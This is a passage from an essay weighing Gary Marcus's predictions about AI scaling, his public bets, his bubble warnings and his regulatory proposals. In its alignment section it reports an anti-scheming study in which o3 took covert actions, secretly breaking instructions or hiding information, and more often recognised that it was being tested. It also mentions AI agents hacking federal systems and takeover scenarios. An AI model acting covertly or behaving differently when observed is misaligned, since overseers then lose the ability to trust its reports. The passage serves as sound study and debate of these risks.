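which is a cut of about 11%. Another 11% takes another tenfold increase, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power, since $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$. Diminishing returns of this kind were therefore part of the law from the start.

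The formula doesn't measure how much ability a model gains from each cut in loss. Loss is an average over every word, and most words are routine. A small fall might come from slightly better guesses everywhere, or from correctly predicting the few words a proof depends on. Loss also covers only pretraining, the text-prediction stage. Kaplan, now at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training with rewards. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

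### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus made his best-known forecast in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and perhaps approaching diminishing returns. He argued that Kaplan's measure tracked word prediction, which is not the same as comprehension, and that the scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He cited work from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent but improved less, or not at all, on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

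He again proposed combining neural networks with symbolic methods. He was encouraged by a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

Marcus gave no date in the essay for hitting the wall, and no score or model size at which it would appear. He also didn't say whether a stall in pretraining would count as a wall if other ways of training the same networks kept working, which turned out to matter a great deal. The title has none of the essay's hedges. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he said he would raise the same concerns again.

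Marcus's warning about truthfulness has held up better than his warning about reasoning. Language models could barely do arithmetic in 2022, but three years later they were achieving gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. Reinforcement learning produced much of that gain, so Marcus can say that bigger pretraining runs were not enough. But this kind of reinforcement learning is still deep learning, which his title said was hitting a wall.

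### When a later model passes his tests

In January 2020 Marcus gave GPT-2 some simple sentences to complete. In its completions, two trophies plus another made five, four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies, and somebody who grew up on Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. That August he and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 short stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold has added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies.

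The blogger Scott Alexander put Marcus's questions to a newer version of GPT-3 in June 2022. In *My Bet*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, he counted five to seven correct answers to nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, and scored the new model 4.5 out of 6 on questions that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples. Alexander described a cycle in which Marcus shows that a model fails a trivial task, argues that the task needs true intelligence, and then finds a slightly harder task when a bigger model succeeds.

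In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that the chance of a correct answer had gone up, but argued that OpenAI had fixed some examples and none of the general problems, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. Davis rightly objected that Alexander had retested only the failures, so he could not have seen any answers get worse. Suppose a model answers each question correctly half the time, at random. Anyone who retests only its failures will see it pass about half of them, even though it hasn't improved. When Davis ran the full set of GPT-3 questions, he found a more modest improvement, and some answers had got worse.

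In his second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander asked why anyone should conclude that a still larger model would fail, given that GPT-3 was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and reasoned noticeably better. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether she lacked a world model. He thought world models might simply be what pattern-matching becomes when there is enough of it, though he was close to 50-50 on this.

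Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had offered the failures as evidence, never as proof. He also gave probabilities, which critics on either side rarely do:

- a 90% chance that AI needs a paradigm shift, against 60% for Alexander;
- an 80% chance that it will need symbol manipulation, against 34% for Alexander;
- a chance of less than 20% that scaling existing kinds of network will be enough for AGI and reliable reasoning.

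Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10, built just like GPT-3 but bigger, could understand whole novels and films and tell when to laugh.

Whether a passed test refutes Marcus depends on what he used it to show. If he said that a system without a world model could not answer a question, a larger text predictor that answers it refutes him unless it has acquired a world model, and he also thought scaling would not produce one. If he offered the question only as one example of many failures, one pass means little, and the better measure is how hard it has become to find the next failure. Marcus more or less accepted this measure when he wrote that GPT-4 might take three paragraphs to break instead of one. By that measure, the trend has gone against him. In 2020 critics could make a model fail with a question about three trophies, and by 2025 they were discussing a puzzle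 that takes 255 moves.

Marcus and Alexander had a similar argument about image generators. Alexander had bet a reader called Vitor that they would handle five awkward prompts by June 2025. He wrongly declared victory after three months, but the judge eventually ruled in his favour, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the specifics but denied that this settled the question of compositionality, the ability to build and understand wholes from their parts.

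### GPT-4, GPT-5 and the loss curve

In the 2022 exchange, Marcus offered to bet that within a day of getting GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected the same thing. Marcus was right that GPT-4 would be unreliable, as OpenAI acknowledged when it released the model in March 2023. But since both sides had expected this, the outcome doesn't favor either of them.

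GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Marcus uses it mainly as an example of overpromising, recalling that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it could do anything a PhD could. Figures OpenAI published later give some support to the view that pretraining had slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Overall progress did not slow, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

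Pretraining then sped up as well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's own code that had been kept out of training. The evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to the figures, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, fell about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

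Caution is warranted because the sample is small, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then made two years of delayed progress at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) adds that two broader capability indexes show no such break.

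Except possibly for the measurement artefact, these explanations all make it unlikely that pretraining has hit a wall. They don't establish how much of the gain came from scale. OpenAI plotted loss against time. Raschka would like to see it plotted against computing power, which would help to separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods. If better methods produced most of the gain, Marcus could fairly say that scale alone was not enough. But those methods would still be ways of training a neural network to predict text, whereas in 2022 he had given 80% to symbols.

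### The offers to Musk

In May 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it, using five tests he had drawn up with Davis. AI would have to pass at least three of them:

- understand a film;
- understand a novel;
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code;
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

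*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes how other backers raised the pool to half a million dollars. Musk did not reply.

In April 2024 Elon Musk forecast AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong, and in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* he relayed an investor's offer to raise the bet to $10 million. Musk's date passed without such a system. In August 2026 Musk said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) pointed out that this was much the same forecast two years later, and he doubts the new date too.

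### The bet with Miles Brundage

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet from Marcus. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

If $p$ is the chance of eight successes, Brundage breaks even when

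$$2{,}000\,p = 20{,}000\,(1-p), \qquad p = \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 91\%$$

By taking the other side, Marcus showed only that he put the chance below 91%, which could mean 80% or 1%. The published terms include a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Both men pledged to donate their full amounts whatever happens, so the winner only gets to choose where the loser's money goes.

| Task | Who can do it now | Evidence by December 2026 |
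|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adults | Unsettled, and inventions count against it |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adults | Unsettled; the difficulty is "reliably" |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adults | Unsettled; a system may search and check, but false statements persist |
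| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adults | Strong for simple games, with near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Experts | Plausible, since software can look up each case |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Experts | Mixed: length is no obstacle, but bugs are |
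| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Exceptional people | No recognised success |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Exceptional people | No recognised success |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Exceptional people | Strong in mathematics; the human share is often in dispute |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Exceptional people | Very strong |

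On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". But the bet's standard is more generous than "solved", because a task counts if it is technically feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. No panel of judges has ruled on any of the tasks, so the table shows evidence, not results.

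By that standard, zero is too low. Proof formalisation is the clearest case. The mathematician Daniel Litt and Davis agreed on a softened version of this task, in which a system must formalise 20 papers from different areas without any failures. The papers may rely only on mathematics that is already in formal libraries or close to it. Claude has since helped to write a complete Lean version of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is much harder than formalising a typical paper. A strict judge might still want the 20 papers, because Claude and its collaborator were formalising their own argument.

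Discovery is harder to score. Within two weeks of Marcus's remark, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that one of the company's models checked the solution in Lean and that the answer covers flows with an external force. The solution would be a strong candidate for the ninth task, but the computing cost at least $15 million, the approach came from two human mathematicians, and others dispute OpenAI's account of who did what. The judges will also have to decide whether mathematics counts as science.

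Litt made his own bet in March 2025, when he gave the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds that by 2030 no AI would produce, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*. He conceded in August 2026. He told Be Giant for *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that no AI had yet done it, but that he expected it very soon. He added that the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

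For long programs, the difficult requirement is that the code be "bug-free". Claude's Lean proof was far longer than 10,000 lines, but ordinary software has nothing like Lean to check it. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed a standard benchmark's tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Few human-written programs of that length are free of bugs either, so the result depends heavily on how strictly the judges read the task.

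Brundage can lose the bet even if AI does most of what an optimist would hope for. He needs AI to pass eight of the ten tasks, so even if it passes the first six, it must also pass two of the last four. He could win without the prize-winning writing tasks, but only if AI passed all the others, including discovery and proofs. Three of the first six tasks forbid making things up, the weakness Marcus has stressed longest. Early in the bet, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

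### The bubble

In August 2023 Marcus asked in his newsletter whether generative AI might turn out to be a financial "dud". He expected that companies training similar models on similar data would have no lasting technical advantage, which would lead to price wars and thin profits. He restated this argument in *The great Generative AI unraveling* on 13 November 2026, as AI shares were falling. Three days later, in *Game over, man?*, he wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped.

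By his figures, Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months. Oracle's were down about 61% since September 2025, when he called the excitement over Oracle's deal with OpenAI "peak bubble". That call was well timed, but his general warning came three years early, and he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. He attributes the fall partly to a change of leadership at Nvidia and to the US midterm elections, neither of which has much to do with whether language models work.

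His forecast about profits has been more accurate. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit in the second. Marcus attributes that profit to subsidies from Musk. Nvidia is a large exception. The day after Marcus declared the game over, it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Marcus replies that Nvidia cannot keep growing by selling chips to companies that lose money on them.

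However, "dud" does not fit the revenue and usage figures. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Marcus cites studies that find little return for businesses that adopt AI, and companies that rehired staff after boasting of replacing them. Investors can lose a lot of money on a product that a billion people use, so the fall in share prices may bear out his economic argument without showing that the technology failed.

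### Goalposts and track records

Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics deny that AI will do something and then, once it has, say that nobody ever doubted it. Since 2022, Marcus has answered that his standards for AI are all in *Rebooting AI*, which he and Davis finished before they had heard of GPT-2.

His bets allow a partial check. Four of the five tests he offered Musk reappear almost word for word in the bet with Brundage. Marcus and Brundage dropped the fifth, a cooking test, because they were leaving out robotics. The tasks carried over have barely changed, but the pass mark is much higher. An AI that could follow films, understand novels and formalise proofs would have counted as AGI under the 2022 terms, but would score only three out of ten under the later ones. Brundage agreed to the later terms, so Marcus didn't impose them.

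Marcus's main claim has also become harder to test. In a comment exchange on Astral Codex Ten, somebody who appears to be Marcus says he claimed in 2022 that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. That may well be true, but the leading companies now add reinforcement learning and tools to their models, so nobody is likely to build the purely scaled model that could prove him wrong.

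The optimists Marcus criticises have often made worse forecasts than he has. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. In 2022 Marcus wrote that it had not replaced any. Musk's 2025 date for AGI was also wrong. Marcus has been right to doubt every AGI deadline that has passed so far, but he badly underestimated how quickly particular weaknesses would disappear. People who bet on particular tasks have a better record than Marcus or the executives. Alexander won his bet on five images, and Besiroglu won his with more than three years to spare.

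## Why he wants regulation while doubting that AGI is near

Marcus expects AGI later than most of the industry does, yet he has for years asked governments to regulate AI strictly. He sees no contradiction, because most of the dangers he describes come from systems that already exist. In his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he wrote that his near-term worry was "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable software with a huge number of users and wide access to the outside world.

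### The case from present harms

Marcus thinks the harm a system does depends on how widely people use it and what they let it do, as well as on how capable it is. Long before ChatGPT, in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet* (2014), he thought superintelligent machines unlikely to arrive soon but warned that people were already handing a great deal of power to automated systems. A chatbot that invents a drug dose does no damage in a laboratory but might kill somebody if millions of people ask it for medical advice. A much less capable system could do worse if an army let it choose targets.

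His second premise is that today's systems are unreliable and easy to misuse. Speaking to Calcalist (2023), he predicted false medical advice, fake scientific articles, extortion with deepfakes and security holes in code written by bots. Unreliability protects nobody from deliberate misuse. If an attack works only 5% of the time and failures cost the attacker nothing, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

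$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

A medical chatbot that is right 95% of the time, on the other hand, misleads one patient in twenty.

Companies also profit from releasing such systems early, while other people bear much of the harm. In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, Hendrix quotes Marcus's complaint that they do this "without them paying a nickel". One of Marcus's examples is xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025, when the company could not stop Grok from producing antisemitic abuse. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, written that month, he concluded that xAI had either skipped the industry's usual safety checks or done them badly. Former employees of other companies have since described similar habits. In *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, Izaguirre (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an engineer who left Anthropic in September 2026, told the New York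 City Council that the companies "run on a startup mindset".

Marcus concludes that somebody outside the companies has to check their systems, and that this cannot wait for AGI.

His specific warnings have a mixed record. In June 2023 he said that elections would go to whoever was better at spreading disinformation. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined election-related uses of AI around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have produced the deceptive content cheaply without AI. His warnings about security seem to have held up better. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) describes a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems, including those of several federal agencies.

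By October 2026 Marcus was making the broader claim that it is "not hard" to argue that generative AI has been a net detriment. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), he lists deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance, harm to artists and a wave of hacks that month. But he doesn't estimate the size of any of these harms, and on the benefits he relies on one economist's argument that many have failed to appear. His case for regulation doesn't depend on the claim, since governments require trials even for drugs that do far more good than harm.

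### Too weak to regulate, or too capable to call mediocre?

Even if AI is as limited as Marcus says, ordinary law may not be enough to deal with its harms. Fraud and negligence are illegal whatever tools people use, and customers can abandon a product that doesn't work. But those laws mostly take effect after the damage, and they require a culprit whom courts can identify and reach. A swindler with a cloned voice may be anonymous and abroad, while the company that supplied the cloning software pays nothing. AI's limits are a stronger argument against a general AI regulator, because a legislature can ban deepfake pornography or make voice-cloning companies liable without creating one.

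The opposite objection is that Marcus must be underrating these systems, because systems that can find and exploit serious software flaws are not mediocre. He takes the danger seriously, and in October 2026 he endorsed a warning by Anthropic's Jason Clinton that the hacking would get much worse before it got better. He could also reply that a program can check whether an attack works, as it can check a proof, so success at hacking is weak evidence of good judgment elsewhere. That is a fair defense of his doubts about AGI, but it doesn't justify calling the systems mediocre.

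More capable models strengthen the case for regulation and change what the rules have to cover. A review before mass release is a sensible safeguard if the main danger is unreliability. But a model that is good at breaking into computers can do damage while its developer is still testing it, before that review begins.

### Can instructions bind a language model?

Marcus also doubts that companies can reliably align LLMs, or make them act as their makers or users intend, because of what he thinks neural networks lack. A programmer can write a payment system that always checks for a signature and stops if there isn't one. When a company gives an LLM the same rule in words, it adds a sentence to the text from which the model predicts its next output. The sentence makes the model more likely to follow the rule, but no separate step has to check the output against it. LLMs' illegal chess moves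 are an example of the rule-breaking that can result.

Marcus cites Grok's outbursts as an example. xAI said that a few small changes to the model's instructions had contributed to them, and Marcus inferred that the company was aligning Grok by trial and error. He doesn't see how alignment through training data can ever work unless systems can "represent and reason about moral principles".

Alignment researchers reply that, besides giving models orders, they train them to follow written principles and to reason about those principles before acting. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to consult rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding information from the user. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Written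 principles can therefore change a network's behaviour a great deal without a symbolic rule inside it, more than Marcus's argument would suggest.

They still don't guarantee how it will behave. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent that faced a thousand such situations would act covertly about four times. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which the researchers found explained part of the improvement.

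Developers can enforce rules outside the network. For example, ordinary software can block an agent from opening certain files. Marcus would presumably welcome that, but it works only for rules that somebody can state exactly. Nobody has written a dependable test for "do not mislead the user", and a symbolic system would need one as much as an LLM does, so his own remedy for alignment is also unproven.

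Some people responsible for alignment are hardly more confident than Marcus is. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science according to *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

### From *The New Yorker* to "maybe 3%"

Marcus took the long-term danger of AI seriously before most academics did. He argued in *Unknown Unknowns* (2013) that human psychology leads people to neglect unclear, distant risks. That October, he wrote in the *New Yorker* essay *Why We Should Think About the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* that machines would probably surpass people at almost everything before the end of the century, and asked how anyone would give them acceptable values. He said in a PBS interview from the same period that nobody had proved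 machines would stay under control, so work on safety should start early.

In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Marcus told Reuters that the letter wasn't perfect, "but the spirit is right". No leading laboratory paused. He did not sign the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Altman and others endorsed that May. Days later, in an interview carried by Briefly under the title *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he described a different path to disaster, in which somebody uses AI to cause havoc in the markets, the United States blames Russia, and the dispute escalates to nuclear war.

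In the field, "p(doom)" means a person's estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe, usually human extinction. Shapira's *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* records that in a May 2025 debate Marcus put his p(doom) below 1%, while Liron Shapira, a podcaster, put his at about 50%. Two months later Marcus raised his figure to "maybe 3%". He was no more impressed by AI, but Grok 4 had convinced him that a reckless and very powerful person, Elon Musk in particular, might put badly controlled AI into weapons or a worldwide fleet of robots. Marcus specified that this AI need not be very smart, which repeats his premise about power and access.

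| | Stated chance of catastrophe | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | Near certainty if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | Nobody knows how to give it the intended goals |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% within about 30 years (2024) | People have no experience of controlling anything smarter than themselves |
| Gary Marcus | "Maybe 3%" (July 2025) | Powerful, reckless people may deploy badly controlled AI |
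| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate |

These figures are opinions, and nobody has the data to calculate them. Shendruk makes this complaint about p(doom) in general, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* makes it about the estimates circulating among AI company staff. An estimate that at least triples in two months because of one product launch illustrates the problem. Taken literally, though, even 3% means an expected 240 million deaths among the eight billion people alive, which would justify strict regulation even if AI caused none of its present harms.

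Coxon warned that humanity might not survive the next five years. In *Two dire warnings* (2026), Marcus disagreed about the timing but found Coxon's account of dangerous thinking inside the laboratories plausible. The next day, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejected the idea that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2030. He argued that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how it could kill every human, since people are resourceful, genetically varied and spread across the planet.

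He directs this argument mainly at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It is a good reason to think that a single pandemic or a brief war would probably leave survivors. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to go on using the planet's matter and energy for its own purposes, and people to die because they depend on the same resources. Being spread across the planet gives little protection against that. Marcus's doubt that such a machine will exist soon is a stronger argument, and it is where he differs most from Hinton, who thinks it could arrive within a couple of decades or less.

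Marcus's disagreement with LeCun is different, since both think LLMs alone will not lead to AGI. LeCun opposes regulating AI research, and Fast Company Middle East quotes him as saying that "there is no correlation between being smart and wanting to take over". Yudkowsky answers that a machine need not want to dominate in order to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Marcus mostly worries about the people who will control the machines.

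He now blames the "Doomers" for making AI companies richer, arguing that every warning of extinction attracts more investment. He offers no evidence that investors respond this way, and rapidly growing revenue is a simpler explanation for the investment. His examples of the Doomers' talent for publicity include the pause letter, which he signed himself.

### The Senate testimony and *Taming Silicon Valley*

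On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee beside Sam Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM. He compared current AI systems to bulls in a china shop. The senators concentrated on Altman, who, as TechCrunch noted, had repeatedly asked them to help regulate his work. When Senator John Kennedy demanded specific rules in plain English, Marcus gave him three:

1. **Review before release.** He wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines. HYGO News has his reason: if a company is introducing something to a hundred million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it".
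2. **Monitoring afterwards.** A nimble agency would watch how systems behave in use, with the power to recall them.
3. **Research.** Public money would go to safer kinds of AI, including systems that can reason about what they are doing.

Altman also supported an agency, and proposed licences for models above a certain level of ability. Marcus wanted an international agency as well, and had called for a global, non-profit one the month before in his talk *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023). Companies sell the same model in many countries, so shared standards would reduce duplicated work and make it harder for companies to seek out the countries with the weakest rules. But such a body could enforce little unless the United States and China agreed to obey it.

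The comparison with medicines has limits. A drug company tests a fixed compound for a stated use, and regulators know roughly what a good trial looks like. An LLM has many uses, its developer may replace it within months, and researchers have not agreed on a test that shows it to be safe. Marcus later told an audience in Seattle that approval should apply to new forms of AI with "considerable risks", GeekWire reported, but someone would still have to identify those forms, probably by testing them.

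*Taming Silicon Valley* turned these proposals into eleven demands. Besides a national agency and international governance, they cover data rights, privacy, transparency, liability, AI literacy, independent oversight, layered oversight, incentives for good AI and research into trustworthy systems. Liability most directly addresses his complaint about who pays. A company that expects to compensate victims has a reason to delay a risky release, even if no regulator foresaw the particular harm. But a victim has to prove that the model caused the damage, and often only the company has the records.

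### Film frames and data rights

His best evidence on data rights comes from tests he ran with Reid Southen, a film concept artist. They published the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024 as *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. Southen found that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Some of his prompts named the film, but the single word "screencap" was also enough to produce recognisable scenes. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced Nintendo's Mario from the prompt "videogame italian".

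The indirect prompts matter most because a user who types them hasn't asked for anybody's property, and the software gives no warning that the picture closely resembles a protected work. Blocking the word "Mario" wouldn't help, because the prompt doesn't contain it. The results also fit Marcus's account of how networks store information. A generator keeps no record of the sources for each picture, so it provides no basis for crediting or paying an artist.

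Southen knew which films to look for, so the tests show that copying happens but not how often. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had searched more systematically in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They took the 350,000 most frequently duplicated images in the training data of another generator, Stable Diffusion, and produced 500 pictures from each caption. They recovered about 100 near-identical copies, or roughly 0.03% of the images they tried. Their definition of a copy was very strict and would have missed many of the close imitations Southen found.

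Marcus had already proposed a remedy in *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023). After a deadline "perhaps three years" away, black-box systems that could not identify their sources and pay the creators would lose legal access to copyrighted material. Inspectors could ask whether a particular work was in a training set, and the companies would pay for the audits. Three years have passed, and Congress has not enacted the proposal.

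Payment for each output may be unworkable because one picture can draw on millions of others through the same weights. Licensing the training set would be simpler, but it would favour the companies with the most money.

### SB 1047 and open weights

That worry about large companies came up again over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Marcus supported the bill but said it would not be nearly enough. Legislators had already removed a proposed new regulatory body, the part closest to his own programme.

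The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and open-source developers. The cost threshold exempted most of them, but she worried that they build on large models that others release freely, and that the owners might stop releasing those models if they could be held liable for what other people did with them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it regulated models according to their cost, regardless of where people used them. A small model in a hospital or a power station might be more dangerous than a large one that writes emails. Marcus's own first premise supports this objection, since it suggests regulating models by use and access as well as by size.

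Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to fit into his programme. Marcus worries that people who download a model can strip out its safeguards and use it for disinformation or crime. His proposed agency could not recall the model, because the copies would be on private computers. LeCun and other defenders answer that open models let outsiders study the technology and stop a few companies from controlling it. Marcus also fears concentrated power, and he told the Senate hearing that badly designed rules could shut out small firms while changing little at the large ones. A strict limit on open weights would carry that risk, so it would have to be justified by what a particular model can do.

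### His campaign in 2026

By 2026 the United States had a lot of AI legislation, but it was disorganized. In May 2026, Marcus, the management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques published *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test* in Fortune. About 150 of the bills had become law. Marcus explains in *US AI policy is a clumsy mess* that the three wanted to give legislators a framework of questions to ask in the right order, and mostly avoided backing particular bills. This approach is more cautious than his demands of 2023, and with it the three take seriously the complaint from business that a patchwork of state laws helps nobody.

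Marcus was blunter in the autumn. On 29 September President Trump met technology executives, and around the same time he signed an agreement on voluntary safety steps for their companies. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) reports Marcus's response that evening. On 5 October, the day of the New York City Council's hearing, Marcus told Fox Business that AI would cost lives. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) also reports his warning that letting the companies police themselves left infrastructure vulnerable.

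By then, Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. Izaguirre reports that a coordinated slowdown still faced several obstacles. Competition is an obvious one, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. A binding rule on all of them would weaken the incentive to keep going, at least within one country, whereas a voluntary agreement would leave it in place.
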